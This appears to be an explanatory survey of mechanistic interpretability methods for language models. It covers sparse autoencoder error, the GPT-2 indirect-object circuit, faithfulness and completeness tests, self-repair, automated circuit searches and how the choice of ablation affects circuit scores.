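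A large component can also have little effect. Shi and colleagues describe a finding by Braun and colleagues that the highest-variance direction at one site had no functional role after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), the reconstruction error was almost perpendicular to the direction that most affects the model's predictions, and the model predicted text better with the reconstruction than with the original activation.

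*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same site in Gemma 3 1B, testing how well the effects of individual latents predict the effect of changing several together. On three tasks, the correlation between FVU and errors in predicting the direction of the combined effect ranged from −0.11 to −0.01. Choosing the SAE with the lowest FVU would therefore have done little to make these predictions more reliable.

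A more direct test is to replace h with ĥ on the prompts of interest and check whether the behaviour persists. If it disappears, the latents are not enough to explain it. If the behaviour persists, the error may still affect other behaviour or contain a backup that the model uses only when another part fails. Researchers who trace circuits through latents include the error as separate nodes so that they can estimate how much influence passes through it.

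## Finding a circuit and testing it for missing parts

A list of latents shows what a layer represents but not how the model combines those representations into an answer. To explain that, researchers look for a circuit. They can build circuits from latents, but most circuit research uses whole attention heads and MLP layers as components. This avoids the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, but the circuit may still omit components that the model uses.

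### How GPT-2 small picks a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that repeat one of two names. If a sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends "John gave a drink to", the model adds "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause. Makelov and colleagues later used the same task to test SAEs.

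The team measured the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 similar sentences, equivalent to giving the correct name about 35 times the probability of the other. The model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced the signal that one head sends directly to the logits with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, while holding the other heads fixed. This technique, called path patching, identified the last heads in the chain. They then used it to find the heads that influence those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, and its main path has four steps:

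1. At the second "John", three duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" (give it a large weight) and record where the repeated name appeared.
2. Two previous token heads and four induction heads detect the repetition by another route. The first pair copies information about "John" to the following word, "went", where the induction heads find it.
3. Four S-inhibition heads, named after the subject of the sentence, carry this information to the final position. There it reduces the next group's attention to "John".
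4. Three name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The other two groups are two negative name mover heads and eight backup name mover heads. The negative heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which limits the penalty when it is wrong. The backup heads do little to raise the logit for "Mary" unless the researchers ablate the main name movers.

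Wang and colleagues also tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. When they patched in outputs that indicated the wrong position for the repeated name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". Outputs that indicated the wrong name but the right position lowered it only to 1.77. The circuit therefore excludes "John" mainly by its position in the sentence.

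### Three ways to test a circuit

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when researchers ablate every head outside circuit C, and F(M) the average for the whole model. To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with that output's average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar.

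**Faithfulness** is how closely the circuit alone matches the model's performance. Wang and colleagues measured it as |F(M) − F(C)|, the gap between the model's score and the circuit's, which should be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score of 3.56.

Many later studies use a normalised score instead. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define it as

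faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

"Clean" is the whole model's score on the original prompts, and "corrupted" is its score on altered prompts that call for a different answer. Suppose the model scores 4 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores 3. The circuit's faithfulness is (3 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 75%. If the corrupted prompts swapped the two names' roles, the model might score −4 instead of 0. A circuit that still scored 3 would have a faithfulness of (3 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 88%. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the corrupted score.

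**Completeness** asks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. To test it, researchers remove the same set of components, K, from both the circuit and the model, and compare what remains:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If any set of components K within the circuit is removed from both the circuit and the model, the difference between their scores should be small. Suppose a model has two routes, A and B, and either is enough for a score of 4. A circuit containing only A also scores 4, so it looks perfectly faithful. But when A is removed from both, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 4, which shows that the circuit is missing B.

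A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so nobody can try them all. Wang and colleagues found only small gaps when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing heads that made the gap larger, and found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's full score. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

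A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative heads, scored within 0.1 of the model, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. But it failed the completeness test much more easily, because the model could often still do the task after losing heads that the small circuit needed. Someone choosing by faithfulness alone would have picked the less complete circuit.

**Minimality** asks whether every component is needed. For each head v, researchers look for a set K that makes v matter once K is gone:

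minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

For each head in a circuit, there should be at least one set K of the circuit's other heads such that removing the head after removing K changes the score by a large amount. Every head in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's score, which is a low threshold. Two backup heads met it only after the researchers had removed the other name movers and the negative heads. Removing either backup head then changed the score from 0.45 to 0.41.

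Because the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, it also led to a correct prediction that adding a second "Mary" would cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. The circuit does not fully explain these errors, because the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover.

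### Why ablating one head can mislead

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started copying "Mary", and the negative heads had stopped lowering its logit as much, with one of them beginning to raise it.

Testing heads one at a time would miss a backup head. As a simplified example, suppose a main head contributes 3 to the logit difference, and a backup contributes 2.8 only when the main head is missing.

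| Ablated | From the main head | From the backup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Main head | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Backup | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the main head costs 0.2 and ablating the backup costs nothing, so both look unimportant. Ablating both costs 3.

Researchers can detect self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for an ablated component, by comparing two measurements. The component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit. Its total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate it and let the rest of the model respond. If the total effect is much smaller than the direct effect, self-repair has occurred.

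Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and later MLP layers that normally lowered the answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, together these changes offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

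The MLP layers can respond this way without any component acting as a backup. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later component reacts by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. No other component has replaced the first, but a researcher who saw only the total effect would underestimate the first component and might overlook the second.

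Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They measured self-repair by subtracting the drop in the correct token's logit after ablation from the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model compensated by more than the head had contributed, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

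Some of this compensation is a side effect of how transformers compute logits. Before the last step, the model divides the final vector by a scaling factor that grows with the vector's length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the vector, so the model divides by less and everything that remains gets slightly larger. If r is the old scaling factor divided by the new one, then

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's direct effect

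Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and r is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's effect. On the tokens where heads contributed most, Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offset about 30% of the direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough figure. They suggest holding the scaling factor fixed during ablation, or at least not setting outputs to zero, because doing so changes the vector's length most.

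A gap between direct and total effects is therefore a reason to look for missing components, but it does not show that any exist. Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about circuit research, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and remain visible despite partial self-repair. The main risk is that researchers wrongly include or exclude borderline components. The problem can be worse on narrow tasks, as the 5% drop in the IOI task shows.

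Components can also share a job without any of them being a backup. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the MLP layers after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1 and the model could no longer do the task. Ablating any one MLP layer except the first had little effect, which had seemed to justify leaving the MLP layers out of the circuit. All the circuit tests left these layers intact, so the 87% score measures how much the chosen heads can do with the help of every MLP layer.

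### What automated searches approximate

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers automate the search, usually over edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The direct approach is to patch each edge with its value from a corrupted prompt, rerun the model, and keep the edge if the output changes by more than a set threshold.

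*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, repeatedly discards the edges whose removal has the smallest measured effect. ACDC approximates a search for the smallest circuit that preserves the model's output, but it never considers most combinations of edges.

When two edges are redundant, so that either is enough to produce the answer, the direct approach drops both, just as single ablations miss backup heads. ACDC removes the first edge, which makes the second essential, so it keeps the second. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, and a small change in the measurements could have made ACDC keep the first edge instead.

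This can make one mechanism look like several. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC on a task in which models continue a repeated sequence, so that "A B C D … A B C" leads to "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common tokens in some runs and rare tokens in others. The circuits had different edges, but circuits found with one kind of token also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

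Repeated runs on tokens of similar frequency also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs to identify a stable core. The edges that appear in only some runs are also worth examining for missing parts, since they may include alternative routes.

Patching every edge separately becomes too expensive in large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as an activation changes. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimated change in the loss is

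(u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient of the loss at v's input)

Estimating the effects of all edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients. The estimate assumes that the gradient on the clean prompt stays the same as the activation changes to its corrupted value. This assumption fails when a component has reached a plateau. Suppose the model's score equals an edge's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 for any higher value. If the clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, patching the edge lowers the score by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect and the search drops the edge.

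Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. With five steps, the activation in this example might take the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first value and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated effect is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The estimate is still below the true effect of 1, but the search no longer misses the edge.

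On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, although patching each edge sometimes did better than both. Both gradient methods' circuits shared many components with circuits that researchers had found by patching, so overlap with a known circuit did not show which method was more faithful. Both methods estimate the effect of changing one edge at a time, so even a perfect estimate would miss edges that matter only in combination.

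A circuit search also needs a rule for when to stop. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used EAP-IG to study how models choose between people and things when completing prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". They kept the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. This circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7–13% in three other models. Circuits found from different samples of prompts overlapped heavily, so the search was stable. However, any circuit chosen this way can leave up to 15% of the measured behaviour unexplained.

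### A circuit made of many small contributions

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies a behaviour that depends on many more heads. The prompts contain labelled examples, such as sentences about bad experiences followed by "bar" and sentences about good ones followed by "foo". The model must then label a new sentence. Because the labels are arbitrary, it has to work out their meaning from the prompt.

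In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence (such as good or bad) to the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads attend to labels whose stored class matches that of the new sentence and copy those labels. Another signal strengthens this process when labels repeat. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label, which counteracts the readers' bias towards recent examples.

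Gao and Gao measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other. Ablating any single reader lowered it by at most 0.09. Ablating twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers made almost no difference. In Llama-3.2-3B, no single head tested had an effect larger than 0.12, but ablating the 24 strongest brakes together raised the margin by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

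When Gao and Gao ablated seventeen of the twenty readers and multiplied the output of the other three by four, the margin recovered only partly, so the readers are not simply copies of one another.

To test the whole circuit, the researchers kept the selected heads and replaced every other head's output with its output on a different prompt that used the same labels. They did this only at the final position, where the model produces its answer, so the test shows whether the circuit can retrieve a label from information the intact model has already stored. Other experiments support their account of how the model stores that information. The table gives the resulting margins for two kinds of arbitrary label.

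| Heads kept at the final position | Symbol labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All (the intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 selected heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of similar size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 selected heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao summarise the 79-head result as about 60% of the margin. The table gives 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words. Replacing outputs with averages instead raises these to 60% and 77%. On any of these measures, the circuit does much better than a random set but misses a substantial part of the computation.

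Much of the missing part was in the first twenty layers. Of the 640 heads there, 636 changed the margin by less than 0.02 when ablated alone. But ablating all the unselected heads in those layers together reduced the margin by 0.16 on symbol labels and 0.29 on rare words, more than a quarter of the model's margin in each case. Any threshold high enough to produce a readable circuit would exclude most of these heads, so the circuit would omit their combined contribution.

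Adding up individual effects does not solve this problem. Before Gao and Gao expanded the circuit to 79 heads, the individual effects of the unselected heads in layers 22 and 23 on rare-word labels almost cancelled out, totalling −0.01. Ablating these heads together reduced performance by 0.36. Removing some heads helped when the others were present but made no difference once the others were gone.

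### Why a score above 100% is a warning

The 189-head circuit adds 110 heads that Gao and Gao found when they repeated the search with meaningful words as labels. On symbol labels, it produces a margin of 1.44, which is 262% of the intact model's margin of 0.55.

A circuit can outperform the whole model only if something outside it normally lowers the score. Here, much of the excess came from leaving out heads in the later layers that lower the score. Ablating the unselected heads in layers 20–27 raised the margin on symbol labels by 0.40, and ablating those in layers 28–35 raised it by 0.35.

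Gao and Gao call the circuit complete because ablating the leftover heads barely reduces performance. This shows that the circuit contains nearly everything needed to produce the right label at the final position. But Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness requires every component the model uses, including those that make the answer less likely. The 189-head circuit's margin differs from the intact model's by 0.89, while the margin with no heads at all differs by 0.69.

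The missing brakes matter for predicting behaviour. When Gao and Gao ablated the 24 brakes they identified in Qwen3-4B, the model tended to choose whichever label came last. A circuit with too few brakes could therefore score well on average but still give the wrong answer when the order of the examples matters.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the IOI circuit. Removing the two negative name movers raised the circuit's logit difference to 4.07, or 114% of the full model's 3.56. A search that keeps the edges with the most positive effect would discard such heads and appear to find a better circuit. Hanna and colleagues therefore select edges by the size of their effect, whether it helps or hurts the answer.

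A circuit can score exactly 100% and still have missing parts. Suppose some of a model's components add 5 to its output and others subtract 1, for a total of 4. A circuit with components that add 4 and none that subtract also totals 4, so it scores 100% even though it lacks components of both kinds. Gao and Gao's final circuit for Llama-3.2-3B came within 0.03 of the intact model on symbol labels but exceeded it by 0.75 on rare words.

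Ablating the leftover components in separate groups can reveal this kind of cancellation. For the 79-head Qwen circuit on symbol labels, ablating the leftovers in layers 0–19 lowered the margin by 0.16 and ablating those in layers 20–27 lowered it by 0.07, while ablating those in layers 28–35 raised it by 0.09. The circuit was missing both components that support the answer and components that oppose it, and its overall score reflected only their net effect.

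## Checking whether a circuit's score can be trusted

A faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and how researchers test it. Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's performance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the procedure, and some versions gave scores above 100% or below 0%. They also compared seven earlier studies and found no two had used the same procedure.

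### Replacing the rest of the model

When researchers test a circuit, they can replace the activations outside it with zeros, averages, or activations from another prompt (resampling).

Zero ablation doesn't require any other prompts. But a component may never output zero in normal use, so later parts of the model can fail simply because their input is unusual.

An average activation over similar prompts keeps what the prompts have in common, such as that the next word in an IOI sentence should be a name. The average is usually closer to normal activations than zero is, but it may still be unlike any of them. For example, if a component's activation is always −1 or 1, its average could be 0.

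With resampling, every replacement is an activation the model produces on another prompt. But these activations also carry details of that prompt, such as a different name, which can interfere with the components the researchers kept.

Miller and colleagues argue that these choices partly define the task. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name, while averages over IOI prompts are better if it should only explain which name the model picks. A reader of the researchers' blog post pointed out, and they agreed, that averaging over general web text instead would remove the information that a name comes next, much as zero ablation does.

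The effect is easiest to see in a model whose computation is known. The tool Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. In one Tracr model, which outputs the share of characters so far that are "x", one connection carries only the position of each character. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which erases the positions, but not under resampling, which changes nothing because positions are the same in every input.

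Conmy and colleagues counted this connection as part of the correct circuit but tested search methods that used resampling, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly. Poor overlap with a known circuit may therefore mean only that the two studies used different ablations.

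On the IOI task, resampling gave lower scores than averaging did, although the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers ablated whole components. The score also rose with the number of prompts in the average. In a blog post on the same work, the researchers say that averaging over about four prompts reproduced the 87% figure. They suspect that an average over very few prompts pushes the model towards particular wrong names.

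### Keeping whole components or single connections

When testing a circuit, researchers can keep its components whole or keep only the connections it lists. Keeping whole components is simpler and takes less compute, because a model has far fewer components than connections. But an attention head kept whole can send its output to every later part of the model, including along connections the circuit leaves out.

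Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much connections outside a circuit can raise its accuracy on the task of continuing a repeated sequence. When they kept only the connections that appeared in the circuits for every type of token they tested, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across five models. When they kept every outgoing connection of the same components, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. The gap was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest, where connections outside the proposed circuit accounted for most of the apparent success.

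For the IOI circuit, by contrast, keeping only the listed connections raised the score to a median well over 100%. The unlisted connections must therefore lower the score on balance, as the negative name movers do. Miller and colleagues found this concerning because this version of the test is the closest to what Wang and colleagues proposed.

We therefore can't assume that testing whole components biases the score in a particular direction. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which researchers describe it. If the description lists connections, the test should ablate connections, and if it specifies token positions, the test should treat each position separately. When they ignored positions in the IOI circuit and ablated the same parts at every position, the score fell.

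A circuit's score can also depend on which activations the test replaces. Restoring the circuit's activations on a corrupted prompt is a more lenient test than corrupting everything outside the circuit, because the restored signals can travel through other parts of the model.

### Choosing what to measure in the output

The logit difference compares two possible answers and ignores all others. It directly measures whether a model favours "Mary" over "John", but a circuit could get a perfect score while ranking "the" above both names. Comparing all output probabilities would catch this, but it would also penalise the circuit for failing to reproduce behaviour that has nothing to do with choosing a name. Counting how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model is easy to interpret, but it ignores any change too small to alter the answer.

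A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the results before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.05 = 98%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit when they averaged the percentages, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

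Even without those extremes, the circuit's scores varied widely between prompts, and the middle half could span as much as 50 percentage points. A circuit can match the model well on average while overshooting it on some prompts and falling short on others, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases too.

This matters most to someone who wants to explain a single answer. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits behind individual answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured the probability of the correct option minus the average for the wrong ones. On one question, this was −0.04 for the model, −0.16 for the model on a corrupted prompt, and 0.10 for the circuit. The usual normalised score is then

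(0.10 + 0.16) / (−0.04 + 0.16) ≈ 2.2

The score suggests that the circuit recovers more than twice the model's performance, although the circuit favours the correct answer and the model slightly disfavours it. Wu and Barez propose a different score:

1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − corrupted|, 1)

This score is always between 0 and 1, and it is 0 for the example. It treats going above 100% as an error, so errors on different prompts can't cancel out. If a circuit scores 50% on one prompt and 150% on another, the usual score averages 100%, while Wu and Barez's averages 50%. But a score of 0 doesn't show how far off the circuit is.

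### When the less accurate circuit scores higher

These differences would matter less if every version of the test ranked circuits in the same order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether a faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits. They compared only circuits of equal size, so that neither could win by including more of the model. Each circuit received two scores:

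- **F** measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the intact model's on 100 prompts. If the model gives each token a probability p and the circuit gives it q, F is minus the average of Σ p log(p/q), a quantity called the KL divergence. A perfect match scores 0 and anything else is negative.
- **Q** is the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit agrees with the intact model, including the model's mistakes.

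Greater-Than is an exception. In this task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and Q counts any later year as correct. The researchers calculated F with zero, mean or resampled ablation, but always used resampling for Q. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher F has the lower Q.

They took published circuits for four tasks and made altered copies by swapping some components or connections for others from outside the circuit. The swaps ranged from a single one to 75% of the circuit. The table shows how often F misranked two altered copies. In the Docstring task, the model completes the documentation of Python functions.

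| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Scores under zero ablation were no better than chance for choosing between Greater-Than circuits. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher F had a Q about 26 percentage points lower on average. On IOI, however, mean ablation misranked more pairs than zero ablation did.

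Geng and colleagues then tested circuits from automated searches. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP 30 times on each task. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep by gradually adjusting a mask over them. The table shows how often F misranked two circuits from the same method and, in those pairs, how much lower Q was on average for the circuit with the higher F.

| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Average loss in Q (resampling) |
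|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Even under resampling, F misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs. Changing the output measure did not help much. Scores based on logit differences misranked 16.4% of pairs, and scores based on probability differences misranked 17.6%.

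The losses in Q are mostly small, however. An accuracy of about 98%, measured on 100 prompts, has a standard error of up to 1.4 points. Using the same prompts for both circuits reduces the noise in the comparison, but some of these pairs may still be too close for Q to rank reliably. The larger losses are harder to attribute to noise. Among the altered circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling involved a loss of at least five points.

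F and Q can also rank two circuits differently without either being wrong. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 on one prompt and 0.95 on another, with the rest going to "John". Circuit A gives "Mary" 0.51 and 0.70, so it favors the same name as the model on both prompts and its Q is 100%. Circuit B gives 0.49 and 0.95, so it favors "John" on the first prompt and its Q is 50%. But B's probabilities are much closer to the model's, and its F is −0.004 compared with −0.102 for A. Geng and colleagues would count this as a misranking, although B is arguably the better account of the model.

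### Restoring what the test replaced

Geng and colleagues suggest that misrankings occur partly because ablation changes the conditions in which a circuit operates. The components that researchers keep receive unusual inputs from the ones they replaced, so one circuit may score higher because it works better with those inputs, not because it reproduces the model's normal behaviour better.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits from the automated searches. The circuits in each pair differed by at least half a point in Q, and F had ranked them in the wrong order on two separate sets of prompts. The researchers left both circuits unchanged but restored some of the intact model's signals on the connections outside them. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections to restore.

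In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. These included 49 of the 50 pairs that came from resampling, so using activations from real prompts does not prevent the problem. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections, typically the missing inputs to a single component, was enough.

These reversals are good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the misrankings. They do not show that the restored score is a better measure of faithfulness, because the restored signals may supply information that the circuit cannot compute itself. Because the search allows up to 50 attempts per pair, how often it would reverse a correct ranking also matters.

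Q has a more basic limitation. Geng and colleagues measured it under resampling, so it reflects how the circuit answers when everything outside it carries signals from other prompts, which is also an artificial condition. When F uses resampling too, the two scores share that condition, which makes them more likely to agree. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits very differently, but not that resampling ranks them correctly. Geng and colleagues also point out that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

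### Circuits that work on only one version of a task

A circuit may fail on prompts that differ only slightly from the ones researchers used to find it. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 versions of four tasks by changing the grammar, the difficulty or the kind of words in the prompts. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each version, keeping the top 5% of connections, and tested each circuit on other versions of the same task.

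In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions compared across three models, each version's circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. A circuit was counted as failing if it was less faithful on the other version than that version's own circuit, by more than random variation could explain.

Some failures were large. In one task, the prompt lists the object in each box, followed by a question about one of the boxes. For Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

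Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit with a high score can contain more than one mechanism. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for a circuit using an equal mix of addition problems and questions about boxes.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the combined circuit's connections, 15% were shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit, and 28% with both, even though the combined circuit looks like a single explanation of both tasks. A researcher who doesn't already know that a set of prompts draws on two mechanisms can't learn this from the faithfulness score. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections seem to matter for each one, finding a circuit for each group, and checking whether each circuit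 works on the other groups' prompts.

### Circuits that depend on the search

Researchers can also find different circuits for the same task. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for important heads in the IOI task by patching each head in turn and flagging those whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They used two kinds of corrupted prompt, one with a different name and one with random noise in the token vectors, and three measures of the output.

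The six combinations each flagged between six and eight heads, so none recovered the full 26-head circuit. Only four heads appeared on all six lists, and the lists together contained nine different heads. With random noise, two of the three output measures missed head 9 in layer 9, one of the three main name movers. Some of the shortfall comes from the high cut-off and from patching one head at a time, which would miss backup heads under any measure.

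A poor choice of corrupted prompt can hide a whole group of heads. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports that none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 by a standard measure of effect when the corrupted prompt swaps one name for another. When the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names instead, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, one of the induction heads ranks second. Induction heads help detect repeated names, and swapping names may leave a repeated name in the prompt. The head that ranked second was also on all six of Zhang and Nanda's lists, so how researchers calculate a head's effect presumably matters as well.

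No search method is best on every task. *IBCircuit* (2026) introduces a method that recovered the known IOI circuit better than its competitors but did worse than ACDC on Greater-Than. Hanna and colleagues recommend comparing methods by faithfulness instead. This avoids treating one published circuit as the only correct answer, but it has all the problems of faithfulness scores.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

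Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuits with different connections may still express the same mechanism, because a search can keep a different redundant route each time it runs.

Repeated searches on the same type of token support this. In the largest model tested, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three resulting circuits. Yet each circuit was about as accurate on new prompts from the other searches as on prompts from its own.

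The researchers also examined connections that appeared only in circuits for one type of token, such as rare words. Adding them to the shared connections improved accuracy on other token types 81–97% as much as on their own type. In another test, they moved activations between prompts with rare words and prompts with common words. In the four larger models, the output followed the transferred activation at least 94% of the time, so these models seemed to represent the answer in much the same way for both.

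To check whether these tests could detect two mechanisms that really were different, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from earlier in the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six models, ablating the later attention heads damaged only copying, while ablating the later MLP layers damaged only recall.

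The circuits for these two rules shared few connections, and the connections specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. The tests can therefore distinguish separate mechanisms from differences in which connections a search happened to select, at least when the separation is this clear. They could still miss small differences, or differences within a single component.

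This makes Rai and colleagues' 86 one-way results hard to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found one-way differences, which they attributed to circuits for rare words being larger and including most of the connections in the circuits for common words. Total size cannot explain Rai and colleagues' results, because their circuits all had the same share of connections. But one version of a task may still need more of a shared mechanism than another. The seven pairs in which neither circuit worked are stronger evidence of separate mechanisms.

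### Models with known circuits

Nobody knows the correct circuit in an ordinary language model, so a proposed circuit can't be checked against it. InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, addresses this with small, partly artificial models whose circuits are specified in advance. MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, provides standard tests for comparing methods of finding circuits or locating where a model stores particular variables. One of its measures is how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's across a range of circuit sizes. Wu and Barez based their score for individual prompts on this measure.

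Known circuits are most useful for exposing a bad test. Geng and colleagues ran their experiment on ten InterpBench models, whose known circuits matched the full models' answers at least 97% of the time. On one of these models, zero ablation misranked the known circuit and an altered copy in 71.7% of comparisons. The circuit with the higher F averaged 61 points lower on Q. Q is unlikely to be the faulty measure here, because the known circuit agreed with the model 99.9% of the time.

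Success on InterpBench is weaker evidence, because its models lack some of the complications of a network trained on ordinary text. For circuits found by automated searches, F under resampling misranked 8.7% of pairs on InterpBench and 18.0% on the four language-model tasks. A method that works on the benchmark could therefore be much less reliable on the models people want to explain.

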